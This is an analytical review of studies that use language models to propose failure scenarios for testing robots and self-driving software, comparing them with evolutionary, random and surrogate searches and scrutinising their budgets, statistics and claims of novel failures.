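One of the two insertion controllers receives only positions, such as those of the arm's joints and the target, so a changed plug affects it only through contact with the socket. The person had focused on the contact surfaces. The other controller also receives a cloud of 3D points from depth cameras, and GPT-4o's deformations changed the plug's visible shape more. Each insertion comparison involves one plug and probably a single run, so neither result is firm. The drawer result is much clearer. The hand-picked points made the robot fail almost completely, with far less distortion of the object.

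### Printed plugs on a real robot

Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the shapes and tested them on real robots. These new trials avoid the bias that comes from picking the worst of many noisy results. A real arm inserted the normal plug in 90% of 40 trials. With two deformed plugs, its success rate fell to 22.5% and 55%, close to the simulated rates of 25% and 45%. Deforming a mustard bottle lowered a second arm's grasping success rate from 80% to 30%, and deforming a screwdriver lowered it from 90% to 35%, with 20 trials for each shape. After retraining in simulation on the deformed plugs, the insertion controller succeeded with them in 90% and 82.5% of real trials.

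These drops show that the optimizer's shapes can cause failures outside the simulator, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-4o helped find those shapes. Goel and colleagues report that the model sometimes chose poor handle points on manufactured parts such as USB connectors, probably because it had seen few of them in training, and that users can then pick the points themselves. They don't say who picked the points for the printed plugs, but it seems a person did. The controller's simulated success rate with the worse plug was 25%, exactly the lowest rate the search reached with hand-picked points, while the search with GPT-4o's points got no lower than about 31%.

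Goel and colleagues tried using an image-generation model to keep deformed shapes realistic, but it also failed on USB plugs. It distorted the connector head even though they had fixed that region in place, and they left the model out of the final system. Song and colleagues report that generative models used in driving tests also commonly perform poorly on underrepresented data. Industrial robots handle many parts that rarely appear in photographs online, so engineers testing them will probably have to choose more of the points by hand.

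### μMOEA: writing the first generation

GPT-4o's choice of points determines what the search can vary. In *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) instead used GPT-4 to write complete scenarios for an evolutionary search. They tested only Baidu's Apollo, running all its driving modules in a simulated part of San Francisco.

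In the μMOEA system, a scenario consists of vehicles and pedestrians, each with a sequence of actions. The language model receives a prompt containing this format, the permitted values, examples, and an instruction to generate road users whose paths disturb Apollo's car and differ from one another. The search scores each scenario on how close Apollo came to a safety violation and on how much the movements differ from those in other scenarios. It is more likely to apply crossover to high-scoring scenarios and mutation to low-scoring ones. A mutation can shift a few values or, for a road user that contributes little, replace or add whole actions. These larger mutations are difficult to represent with a fixed list of settings.

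The software also prompts GPT-4 later if the best scenarios stay the same for several generations. The prompt lists which scenarios caused violations and which did not, and requests new ones unlike those already found. The software then measures how different the new scenarios are and repeats the request if they are too similar.

Tian and colleagues ran μMOEA for 24 hours and repeated the experiment five times. They also removed each of GPT-4's two roles in turn, and ran MOSAT, an earlier evolutionary search without a language model.

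| Version | Tests per violation | Time to first violation | Types of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full μMOEA | 12 | 11 min | 10 |
| Random first generation | 12.7 | 39 min | 10 |
| No new GPT-4 scenarios during the search | 24.3 | 17 min | 6 |
| MOSAT | 62.1 | 16 min | 6 |

Starting from GPT-4's scenarios instead of random ones brought the first violation forward by 28 minutes. At the average testing rate, the first violation came after about 29 tests instead of 106. Over the full day, however, the version that started from GPT-4's scenarios found 313 violations and the random version found 308, and they took 14 and 15 hours, respectively, to find all ten types. A good first generation is therefore valuable when engineers can run only 50 tests, but makes little difference when they can run 4,000.

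Five runs can't establish how much time GPT-4's first generation saves, because the time to the first violation varies so much. MOSAT also started from random scenarios, yet it found its first violation after 16 minutes on average, with individual runs taking 2 to 28 minutes. In the comparison with MOSAT, μMOEA averaged 7 minutes, not 11.

Adding new scenarios during the search made a larger difference. Without them, the search needed twice as many tests per violation and missed four types of violation. However, Tian and colleagues did not try inserting random scenarios at the same moments. Any new scenarios might have helped a stuck search, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from GPT-4's understanding of traffic. GPT-4 also doesn't explain the whole advantage over MOSAT, because μMOEA changed the rules for mutation and crossover too.

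### Large edits by the model, small ones at random

In μMOEA, ordinary software makes most of the changes between generations. An earlier system gave more of that work to a language model, which had difficulty making small changes. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* that language models tend to produce common numbers. When asked to change 1.5 within a range of 0 to 10, a model is more likely to return 1 or 2 than 1.7.

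This matters most close to a failure. Suppose a controller fails only when the gap is between 11.2 m and 11.8 m, and a test at 12 m ended in a near miss. A model that suggests 10, 11 and 15 m will keep missing the failure, while a random change of up to 1 m in either direction from 12 m has a 30% chance of hitting it each time.

Xu and colleagues therefore built LLMTester to make both kinds of change. It keeps a database of scenarios and ranks them by how badly the tested policy performed. If the selected scenario is among those where the policy did worst (initially the worst 10% to 25%, depending on the task), LLMTester makes a small random change. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini analyses the scene, predicts how it will unfold and rewrites it to be harder. The prompt includes earlier unsuccessful edits, such as those that made the task easier or impossible. If the search starts finding fewer failures,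 LLMTester limits random changes to a smaller share of the database.

LLMTester was compared with MDPFuzz, which changes scenarios only at random. LLMTester uses MDPFuzz's rules for selecting and storing scenarios, so the main difference is how the two systems change them.

| Tested policy | Tests | Failures, MDPFuzz | Failures, LLMTester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3,000 | 56 | 150 |
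| Two-legged walking | 2,000 | 92 | 197 |
| Driving, trained by reinforcement | 2,000 | 80 | 297 |
| Driving, trained by imitation | 2,000 | 129 | 198 |
| Several agents sharing a space | 2,000 | 111 | 180 |

In three of the environments, Xu and colleagues also ran a version in which the model made every change. It beat random testing, but the version that mixed the model's large edits with small random ones found more failures at almost every stage and called the model 5% to 56% less often. Both kinds of edit therefore contributed. Finding more failures did not always mean finding more varied ones. On the aircraft task, LLMTester found nearly three times as many failures as MDPFuzz, but when Xu and colleagues divided the possible starting states into cells, each method's failures fell into 22 cells.

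### Tests of numerical tuning

Xu and colleagues describe the preference for round numbers but don't measure it. Other studies have tested language models as numerical optimizers more directly, usually by showing a model past settings and their scores and asking for better ones. Almasi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models lacked numerical precision and were unstable. Reordering the prompt could switch them between nearly random sampling and a greedy search around one point.

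*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) includes its own experiment comparing language models with two population searches, CMA-ES and particle swarm optimization, on four standard test functions. Both population searches still performed well with ten settings. The language models did worse and fell further behind as the number of settings grew. They were more usable for the narrower task of adjusting an optimizer's step size, especially when they could pick from a few fixed options.

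*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) still found this greedy behaviour in three language models. They covered less of the search space than any of the competing optimizers and lost to CMA-ES on test functions with five settings. They also lost on physical tasks, where good solutions were isolated and the search had to explore. Prompting them to act as Bayesian optimizers didn't help. Their written reasoning showed them trying to follow a slope downhill from one point to the next. A search for failures would have the same problem if the dangerous scenarios formed several small, separate groups.

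*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) introduced Centaur, a hybrid that also beat the three models on these tasks. CMA-ES proposes every test, and a language model sees 30% of the proposals and may replace them. CMA-ES then learns from all the results, including those of the replacements. The designers chose CMA-ES partly because its state is easy to describe in a prompt. The centre of its distribution is an actual configuration and the width is a single number, whereas a Gaussian process's predictions over many settings are hard to summarise.

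When given the option, the model with 27 billion parameters replaced all the proposals it was shown, and the one with 0.8 billion replaced 95%. CMA-ES therefore stayed in control only because of the 30% limit. AutoODD's language model also used the surrogate poorly when it could choose what to look up.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared 15 models by using each to propose changes in evolutionary searches on eight tasks. Models with better first answers tended to finish with better results, but some with nearly identical first answers soon differed in performance. Some cheaper models beat stronger ones because they refined earlier solutions more reliably. Engineers choosing a model for failure search can learn more from a short trial search in a fast simulator than from general benchmark scores.

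### Choosing the hazard and tuning the numbers

These studies support having the language model choose the kind of hazard and an optimizer set the exact numbers. The most direct evidence is the Geometric Red-Teaming ablation, in which GPT-4o's choice of points helped much more when a population search set the distances. Xu and colleagues divided the work similarly, switching to random changes once a scenario was close to failure.

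*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) follows the same division but does not include the search. A language model drafts a formal description of the roles and events in a scene, and a compiler and solver work out the vehicles' movements. Of 204 scenarios that passed the system's own check, 203 were valid according to separate software. The solver does not adapt the scene to the planner under test; the paper leaves that to future work. An optimizer could add this step by searching for the values at which a particular planner fails.

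People can also pick the hazard. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot policies that take images and instructions in everyday language. Human annotators placed a dangerous or fragile object in each scene, such as a knife on the rim of a bowl that the robot had to lift. An optimizer then moved the object towards the gripper's path for up to ten rounds. Each of the 135 scenes took three to five minutes to build and check, for a total of about 7 to 11 hours.

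Before any optimization, a single attempt at a scene triggered the intended unsafe behaviour 39% to 57% of the time, depending on the policy. With up to ten rounds of optimization, the rate was 65% to 95.5%. Some of that rise comes from having more attempts, because five attempts at the original scenes triggered the behaviour 49% to 83% of the time. The annotators worked from a fixed list of objects and violations, which Zhang and colleagues say limits the variety of risks they can find. A language model could extend such a list, but *RedVLA* did not test this.

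A language model can also screen scenarios before anyone runs them. *SAFLITE* (2024) adds one to existing test generators for drones. An engineer describes an interesting result, such as a drone changing altitude when it should hover, and the model predicts which test cases are most likely to produce it. With three generators, the number of tests that caused violations rose by 234.5%, 33.3% and 17.8%. The model only has to compare candidates, so its poor numerical precision matters less.

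The models behind the main results are old. GPT-4, which wrote μMOEA's scenarios, came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed in May and July 2024. Newer models may recognise a USB connector and pick better points on it. They may also be better at small numerical changes, although *Prior Knowledge or Search?* reported greedy searches as recently as May 2026. A model that can run code can call CMA-ES instead of guessing the numbers.

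## Whether proposals find failures in fewer tests

Suppose a search that starts from a language model's proposals finds a collision after 10 tests, and a search without them takes 20. The proposals saved 10 tests only if the two searches were otherwise alike. Both have to draw on the same scenario space, because otherwise one could find a failure sooner just by having more dangerous scenarios to choose from. Both also have to be allowed the same number of tests, including those used to try the proposals. The search without proposals should use earlier results to choose later tests, since random testing is easy to beat. Engineers also have to count the time and money that the language model uses.

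### Same budget, same start, model time included

*What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), a study of tuning software settings, shows how to count the budget. Each search may measure 24 configurations. Four are opening examples, four are the language model's proposals, and an ordinary optimizer picks the other 16. Two versions of the search also use 10 measurements to gather statistics before the model proposes anything, which leaves the optimizer only 6. Leaving those 10 out of the count would make these versions look better than they are.

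A good starting point can also be mistaken for the model's knowledge. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), a search advised by a language model scored 88.7% after one evaluation, compared with 86.3% for a Gaussian-process search and 83.7% for random search. But its first configuration was a default that a person had chosen. When random search started from the same default, the advised search led by only 0.2 percentage points after two evaluations. It had no lead after five and was 0.4 points behind after 12. In failure search, the equivalent default is a scenario that any engineer would try first, such as the closest permitted cut-in.

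Model time can outweigh the tests saved. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, had a language model search for inputs that make a simulated system break a formal requirement. With GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort, each round took 82 seconds on average for a simulated car. For one requirement, the model needed 3.3 simulations on average, and the best competing tool, which uses a surrogate, needed 7.4. If a simulation takes t seconds, the surrogate tool's own computing is free, and the whole 82 seconds is model time, the language model is faster only if

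3.3 × (t + 82) < 7.4 × t

which means t has to exceed about 66 seconds. The language model would therefore lose time on a fast simulator but save time on a robot that takes several minutes per trial.

### Teach-to-Crash and PAFOT: two searches on one grid

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, October 2026), a driving study, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It compared a search run by two language models with PAFOT, a genetic search that uses the same kind of grid, and also ran ChatScene.

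The grid has nine cells and moves with the tested car, which is always in the middle one. Two other cars each follow six instructions, one for every 10 seconds of a 60-second test. Each instruction gives a target cell and a speed from 0 to 60 mph. For example, a car might start at the front left at 32 mph and then move directly ahead of the tested car. The grid keeps the other cars close, so the search wastes few tests on cars too far away to matter. With eight cells to choose from at each instruction, the two cars still have about 69 billion possible sequences of target cells, not counting speeds.

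*PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) starts with random sequences of instructions. It scores each scenario on how close the cars came, how soon they would have collided, how far they fell short of a safe distance, and how long the test ran. The best quarter of scenarios goes into the next generation. Crossover swaps a car between two scenarios, and mutation changes one instruction. PAFOT also runs extra mutations around promising scenarios and restarts at random when the search stalls. In its original experiment, 3,981 of 4,945 tests (81%) ended in a collision, compared with 997 of 4,000 (25%) for random testing, so it is a strong baseline.

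Teach-to-Crash replaces the genetic operators with two language models. The Student, GPT-5 nano, writes ten scenarios per round based on the results of the last ten tests. The Teacher, GPT-5 mini, writes a line of guidance for the Student when the search stalls. For example, the guidance might be to make one car cut in more sharply while the other blocks the tested car's escape. Ordinary software discards scenarios in the wrong format and clips out-of-range numbers.

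Software also decides whether the search has stalled. After each round, it calculates the collision rate and the average time to collision over the last ten tests, with an estimate for tests that ended safely. The search counts as making progress only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The collision rate is at least 90%, or at least 2 percentage points higher than when the search last made progress.
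- The average time is at most 12 seconds, or at least 1 second shorter than when the search last made progress.

Suppose that when the search last made progress, the collision rate was 80% and the average time was 18 seconds. A new round with ten collisions in ten tests and an average time of 17.5 seconds counts as stalled, because the average fell by only half a second.

Ghazal and colleagues ran each method 10 times on the same map in the CARLA simulator, with the same driving software in the tested car. In Setup A, the car could drive at the 60 mph limit, and in Setup B, they slowed it to about 48 mph. The methods ran similar numbers of tests. In Setup A, Teach-to-Crash ran about 449 tests per run, and the published ratios imply about 472 for PAFOT and 384 for ChatScene.

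The scenario spaces may also differ. PAFOT lets a car move only to a neighbouring cell, and it changes any instruction that would take a car straight through the tested car, such as from the front left to the rear right. Ghazal and colleagues don't describe such a check in Teach-to-Crash, and without one, collisions could be easier to produce. ChatScene doesn't search the grid, and its cars often start far away, so its results depend on its scenes as well as on how it searches.

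### Collisions per test and per hour

| | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup A: tests with a collision | **91.1%** | 77.7% | 52.4% |
| Setup A: collisions per simulated hour | 127.7 | **161.8** | 42.5 |
| Setup B: tests with a collision | **90.5%** | 80.5% | 75.7% |
| Setup B: collisions per simulated hour | 144.7 | **197.1** | – |

Teach-to-Crash found more collisions per test than PAFOT in both setups, but PAFOT found more per simulated hour. PAFOT's hourly lead was statistically significant in Setup B (p < 0.001) but not in Setup A (p = 0.063). Collisions per hour matter more in simulation, while collisions per test matter more on hardware, where people have to reset the scene every time.

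The hourly figures for PAFOT don't fit the rest of the results. A collision ends a test early, so a method with fewer collisions per test could still find more per hour if its collisions happened sooner. But PAFOT's collisions happened later than Teach-to-Crash's in Setup A, after an average of 22.4 seconds compared with 17.4. In 100 PAFOT tests, about 78 collisions at 22.4 seconds and 22 safe tests at 60 seconds would take 51 minutes. This works out to 91 collisions an hour, but the reported rate is 161.8. The same calculation gives 155 for Teach-to-Crash and 42 for ChatScene, whose reported rate is 42.5.

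In Setup B, the calculation gives 141 collisions an hour for Teach-to-Crash, close to the reported 144.7, but only 91 for PAFOT, again well below the reported 197.1. PAFOT's collisions came after 25 seconds on average, so even if its safe tests took no time, it could find only about 144 an hour. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues found 3,981 collisions in 38.7 hours with the original PAFOT, or 103 an hour.

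Ghazal and colleagues suggest that a few PAFOT runs found a cluster of almost immediate collisions. But PAFOT's average collision time varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds in Setup B, so an error or a different way of counting time seems more likely. If the collision rates and times are right, Teach-to-Crash was ahead in both units.

Neither unit includes the time the language models take, which Ghazal and colleagues don't report. A run in Setup A had 45 rounds, about 35 of them guided by the Teacher. If the models took as long per round as they did for Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues (82 seconds for GPT-5 mini and 11 for GPT-5 nano), they would add nearly an hour to about three hours of simulated driving. Teach-to-Crash would still be ahead of PAFOT's recalculated rate, but by less.

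### What the Teacher contributed

Ghazal and colleagues report that Teacher-guided scenarios produced over 77% of the collisions, but these scenarios also made up 78% of the tests in Setup A.

| | Share of tests | Share of collisions | Tests with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup A, Teacher-guided | 77.7% | 77.3% | 90.8% |
| Setup A, Student alone | 22.3% | 22.7% | 92.6% |
| Setup B, Teacher-guided | 89.6% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
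| Setup B, Student alone | 10.4% | 10.6% | 91.8% |

The Student alone had a slightly higher collision rate than guided scenarios in both setups. The hourly rates in the same ablation don't measure how fast each group found collisions, because each is the group's collisions divided by the time for all tests. In Setup A, the rates were 98.3 collisions an hour for scenarios guided by the Teacher and 29.4 for the Student alone, which add up to the whole system's rate of 127.7. The gap between them reflects how often each group ran.

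The Teacher may still have helped. The software called it after rounds that had stalled, so it may have been guiding the search at harder points. The Student also received the results of earlier Teacher-guided scenarios and could copy what worked. To measure the Teacher's effect, researchers would have to run the Student alone for all 45 rounds and compare those runs with complete runs that included the Teacher.

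The search also consulted the Teacher often. Collisions took an average of 17.4 seconds in Setup A and 19.2 in Setup B, so the 12-second target was probably out of reach. As a result, most rounds counted as stalled even when nearly every test ended in a collision.

### How different the collisions were

Ghazal and colleagues measured variety by counting "failure clusters" and found about 405 per run for Teach-to-Crash in Setup A. But each run had only about 409 collisions, so almost every collision counted as its own cluster.

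The definition of a cluster makes this nearly inevitable. Two collisions belong to the same cluster only if each car has the same cell and the same 10 mph speed band in all six of its instructions. Each instruction has 56 possible values (eight cells times seven speed bands), and a scenario has twelve instructions. If one car drives at 29 mph instead of 31 mph for 10 seconds, the scenario falls into a different cluster.

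A typical collision happens 17 seconds into the test, during the second of each car's six instructions. The last four never run, but they still help determine the scenario's cluster. Two scenarios can therefore be identical up to the impact and still count as different failures.

ChatScene's 201 collisions fell into about 199 clusters, so few were repeats, and its total is lower because it found fewer collisions. PAFOT's 367 collisions fell into about 236 clusters, so more of them were repeats. Ghazal and colleagues also report a unique-failure ratio, the number of clusters divided by the number of tests. Teach-to-Crash's ratio is 0.90, almost the same as its collision rate, so the ratio adds little information.

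The other measure is a distance based on how many instructions two scenarios share, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). In Setup A, Teach-to-Crash scored 0.54, ChatScene 0.52 and PAFOT 0.34. At a distance of 0.54, two scenarios share seven or eight of their twelve instructions. By this measure, Teach-to-Crash's scenarios were clearly more varied than PAFOT's but hardly more varied than ChatScene's.

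Collisions also differ in whether the tested car could have avoided them. Ghazal and colleagues called a collision avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. This rule is rough because it counts a collision as avoidable when a car is hit from behind on an empty road, even though braking would not have helped.

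Teach-to-Crash found 37 avoidable collisions per 100 tests in Setup A, compared with 24 for PAFOT and 12 for ChatScene. In Setup B, it found 73, compared with 25 for PAFOT and 59 for ChatScene. The avoidable collision rate is a better measure of useful failures per test than the raw collision rate, on which Teach-to-Crash also leads. The Setup A result is uncertain because the Teach-to-Crash figure had a standard deviation of 18 between runs.

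### When a quarter of random tests crash

Ghazal and colleagues did not run random tests, but Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues did, on the same map with two other cars and the same type of controller. A quarter of those tests ended in a collision. At that rate, random testing takes about four tests on average to find its first collision and Teach-to-Crash takes little more than one, so the language models save about three tests.

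Saving tests matters far more when only one scenario in a thousand fails, but nobody has tested the Student and Teacher on a controller that rarely crashes. If the last ten tests all ended safely, the Student would have no collision to imitate and would have to work from estimates of how close the cars came to colliding. The collision rate would stay at zero, so the software would call the Teacher after every round. The two models might still do well under these conditions.

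### A language model against surrogate tools

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did include rare failures. They used 21 requirements from an annual competition for tools that search for failures in simulated systems, including cars, an aircraft and a steam condenser. Their system, LLM-Falsifier, prompts GPT-5 mini with the requirement, the input names and the results of up to ten recent simulations. GPT-5 mini chooses the next input directly, without a surrogate.

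FReaK was usually the strongest competitor. It fits a surrogate to past simulations and calculates which input should come closest to breaking the requirement. Each tool had ten runs per requirement. The table gives the number of successful runs and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs.

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays at or below a speed of 120 for 20 s | **10 (1.0)** | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
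| Chasing cars, requirement CCx | **10 (9.0)** | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
| Neural-network controller, standard version | 1 (97.0) | **10 (2.0)** | 10 (38.6) |
| Gear changes, first requirement | 0 | **10 (8.7)** | 1 (923.0) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | **10 (45.1)** | 0 |

LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements, it found a failure with its first simulation in every run. To break the speed limit, for example, it held the throttle fully open without braking. A surrogate has no data before the first simulation, so it can't infer that these inputs would work.

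Much of this advantage comes from knowing what the inputs mean. When the prompt gave the inputs only as numbered dimensions, the smaller GPT-5 nano needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and it failed to break it in one of ten runs. When the prompt included the input names and the requirement, it needed 1.4 on average and succeeded in every run. But an engineer would also think of full throttle. Holding the throttle and brake at their highest or lowest values gives only four combinations, and one of them breaks the limit. Random search is a poor baseline here because it almost never keeps the throttle fully open for long enough.

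The model did badly where names gave little help. Random search found a violation of the standard requirement for the neural-network controller in every run, but LLM-Falsifier did so in only one. To save money, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues limited LLM-Falsifier to 100 simulations per run, while the other tools could use up to 1,500. Random search took 39 simulations on average and would usually succeed within 100, so the lower limit doesn't explain the result. The gear requirements were also hard, but because gears change in steps. The safety score often stays the same when the input changes, so the model can't tell whether it is getting closer to a failure.

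These results suggest using the model first and the surrogate afterwards. Engineers who ran five of the model's suggestions before switching to FReaK would catch the failures that the model finds immediately, and would lose at most five simulations if it found none. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues propose a similar combination for future work but did not test one.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the same surrogate search on a robot or vehicle with and without a language model's proposals. The existing comparisons each leave out part of it:

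- Martin and colleagues removed or changed the surrogate's part in AutoODD, but never removed the language model.
- Mondelli and colleagues showed that a surrogate found more collisions than well-spread random tests, but used no language-model proposals.
- Tian and colleagues found a first violation sooner when GPT-4 wrote the opening scenarios for μMOEA, but an evolutionary search chose the later tests and the advantage nearly vanished over a full day.
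- Goel and colleagues needed fewer rounds to make a grasping robot fail when GPT-4o chose where to deform the object, but they used a population search.
- *Learning from Risk* (2025) compares one learned traffic generator with and without guidance from a language model, but no surrogate chooses the tests.
- Liu and colleagues made the right comparison with LLAMBO's starting points and got better early results, but for hyperparameter tuning.

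*Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025), a study of software engineering tasks, also has the right design. It gave the same search method four opening examples, either random or written by a language model. On problems with few settings, the search ranked in the top group every time with the model's examples and 27% of the time with random ones. On medium-sized problems, the figures were 50% and 21%. The benefit shrank as the number of settings grew, so it may be small for complex driving scenes. The model's examples also worked well when the search then concentrated on promising areas, but much worse when it explored uncertain ones.

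Researchers could run the missing comparison on data like that of Awasthi and colleagues, who simulated all 1,331 scenarios in their grid. They could start one Gaussian-process search from 15 scenarios picked by a language model and another from 15 evenly spread ones, then count how many tests each search needs to find both kinds of failure. They could repeat this hundreds of times without running any new simulations.

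Researchers would need to run each version many times, because the number of tests before a first failure often varies about as much as its average. If the true average were 20 tests, the average measured over ten runs would be below 14 or above 26 about a third of the time. With 100 runs, the typical error would fall from about six tests to two. Failures in this grid are fairly common, at 8% of scenarios, so researchers would also have to repeat the comparison on a controller that seldom fails.

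## Whether proposals reach failures nobody had described

Language-model proposals depend on human descriptions. The models learned from human text, and engineers often prompt them with human categories, such as AutoODD's fixed keywords. Other systems start from crash records, such as the US crash reports that Safa and colleagues turn into driving tests. The proposals may therefore lead mainly to failures people have already described. A search could then find its first failure quickly and still miss faults nobody would have thought to test for.

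Safety standards require engineers to look for both known and unknown failures. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that verification concentrates on known unsafe scenarios and validation on unknown unsafe ones.

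### An example with 1,000 scenarios

Suppose a test space contains 1,000 scenarios, and 20 of them fail. Human descriptions cover 100 scenarios, including 15 of the failures, which leaves five failures undescribed. Each test picks a scenario at random, with equal probability, and may repeat an earlier one. Finding the first failure then takes 1,000/20 = 50 tests on average, and finding the first undescribed failure takes 1,000/5 = 200.

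Now suppose that only a share u of the draws covers the whole space uniformly, and the rest go to the 100 described scenarios. The chance of a failure on each draw is

(1 − u) × 15/100 + u × 20/1,000

and the chance of an undescribed failure is u × 5/1,000.

| Uniform share | Average draws to first failure | Average draws to first undescribed failure | Chance of an undescribed failure in 100 draws |
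|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | never | 0% |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 400 | 22% |
| 80% | 21.7 | 250 | 33% |
| 100% | 50 | 200 | 39% |

With a 10% uniform share, the search finds its first failure about seven times as fast as uniform testing, but takes ten times as long to find one nobody had described. Counting only the tests before the first failure would make this search look far better than uniform testing.

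Reserving more tests for unguided search fixes much of the problem. On average, raising the uniform share from 10% to 50% brings the first undescribed failure forward by 1,600 draws and delays the first failure of any kind by only four or five. An engineer with 100 tests could run 20 guided ones first, which have a 96% chance of finding a described failure. Drawing the other 80 uniformly gives a 33% chance of finding an undescribed one. Drawing all 100 uniformly raises that chance only to 39% and leaves a 13% chance of finding no failure.

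However, uniform draws cover only the settings that somebody has listed. Undescribed failures may also be much rarer than five in 1,000. If so, a surrogate that ignores the proposals would probably make better use of the reserved tests than random draws. πBO's fading weights also move the search towards unguided choices, but gradually.

### How broad a description is

Whether a failure counts as described depends on how broad the descriptions are. "Collision with another vehicle" covers nearly every crash in these experiments, while "a car cuts in 5 m ahead" is narrow enough to exclude the invented controller's fault at 10 m.

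The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has a widely used list that sorts crashes into 37 types by what happened just before them. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* uses this list to measure coverage. Of the 37 types, 23 involve another road user and suit the system's method. The available maps and traffic data could represent 16 of those, and the system produced valid scenarios for 11, which account for 46.9% of all crashes. This measure is useful for finding gaps among the listed types, but a scenario of an unlisted type would not raise the score.

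Tests of other AI systems also concentrate on known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 benchmarks and found that 170 covered risks that people had already verified and were monitoring. Only two dealt with entirely unforeseen behaviour.

### Known hazards in new combinations

A language model can combine hazards that no report mentions together. For example, a list of known hazards might include wet floors and pans of hot oil but not a robot carrying a pan of hot oil across a wet floor. Ten known hazards give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and crash reports may contain few of these combinations. *ARGOS* (2026), which derives safety requirements for robots, criticises earlier hazard-analysis tools for starting from a fixed list of robot functions, such as "lift", and looking up past risks for each. It instead reasons from attributes to try to find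 hazards that have several causes.

*Txt2Sce* (2025) similarly recombines driving scenes. It turns accident reports into starting scenarios, changes individual parts, and assembles the parts into new scenarios. Its evaluation sorts the results by the same features that the system changes, so it shows that the system produces many combinations, but not whether any were missing from human lists.

Combining hazards also makes the search less focused. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, suppose combinations expand the proposals from 100 scenarios to 500 and add three of the five undescribed failures. A search that draws only from these 500 takes about 28 draws on average to find its first failure, up from about 7, and about 167 to find its first undescribed failure. Both figures are lower than for uniform testing, but most of the speed advantage is gone, and the search still can't reach the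 other two undescribed failures.

### A library that the model can extend

*Seeking to Collide* (Mei, Nie et al., 2025) compared a fixed list of dangerous behaviours with one that a language model can extend. It used 81 recorded, collision-free traffic scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, 50 on straight roads and 31 at intersections.

For each scene, the language model receives the positions and movements of the tested car and the surrounding vehicles. It then picks the library behaviour that would make one particular vehicle most dangerous, and sets that vehicle's acceleration. Each behaviour's code calculates where the vehicle should end up, and a planner draws a smooth path to that point. If no stored behaviour fits the scene, the model can name a new one and generate code for it. Software adds the new behaviour to the library for later scenes.

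The only behaviours in the fixed library were following too closely and emergency braking. Mei and colleagues also tested a conventional motion-prediction model. It produced several possible paths for the other vehicle, and they used the most dangerous one.

| Method | Scenes with a collision | Average minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0% | 1.62 s |
| Motion-prediction model | 41% | 1.73 s |
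| DeepSeek-V3, fixed library | 22% | 2.03 s |
| DeepSeek-V3, extendable library | 65% | 1.09 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, extendable library | **75%** | **1.08 s** |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model in both cases, replacing the fixed library with the extendable one raised the collision rate from 22% to 65%. But the fixed library was a weak baseline. Its two behaviours mostly suit a car travelling ahead of or behind the tested car, so they are little use when paths cross at an intersection. On average, they left more time to collision than the original recordings did. A fairer test would give the fixed library all the behaviours an engineer could list in an afternoon.

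The full set added five behaviours to the original two: an aggressive cut-in, driving into the oncoming lane, rushing through an intersection while turning left, rushing straight through one, and drifting sideways on a straight road. All of these are familiar. NHTSA's list includes lane changes and turns at junctions, and UN Regulation 157 describes cut-ins. Mei and colleagues had labelled the most dangerous behaviour in each scene by hand, using the same seven categories. DeepSeek-R1's choice matched their label in 81.5% of scenes and DeepSeek-V3's in 74.1%.

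They present another behaviour, the "Blind-Side High-Speed Merge", as a discovery. Two cars turn left side by side, and one merges into the other's path at speed. The first version of the code produced a near miss, and a revised version produced a collision. The behaviour was new to the library, but it combines a left turn with a cut-in, which the library already contained, and drivers who use junctions with two left-turn lanes could probably have described it.

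Mei and colleagues don't say what software controlled the tested car. If the car followed its recorded path, a collision would show that another vehicle could hit it, not that a controller had failed. The experiment shows that a short list can severely limit a search and that a language model can lengthen the list. It provides no evidence that the model found failures people could not have described.

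### How far a search moves from its starting point

Optimization can lead a search to failures outside the description it started from. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a search that produced six types of attack, although its only objective was to cause a collision and it had no list of scenario types. Attacks on one planner, DiffusionDrive, were mostly cut-ins, while attacks on another, SparseDrive, were spread more evenly across the types. The paper attributes the prevalence of cut-ins to a weakness in DiffusionDrive. If that is right, the search exploited faults in a particular planner, which general text about traffic is unlikely to describe.

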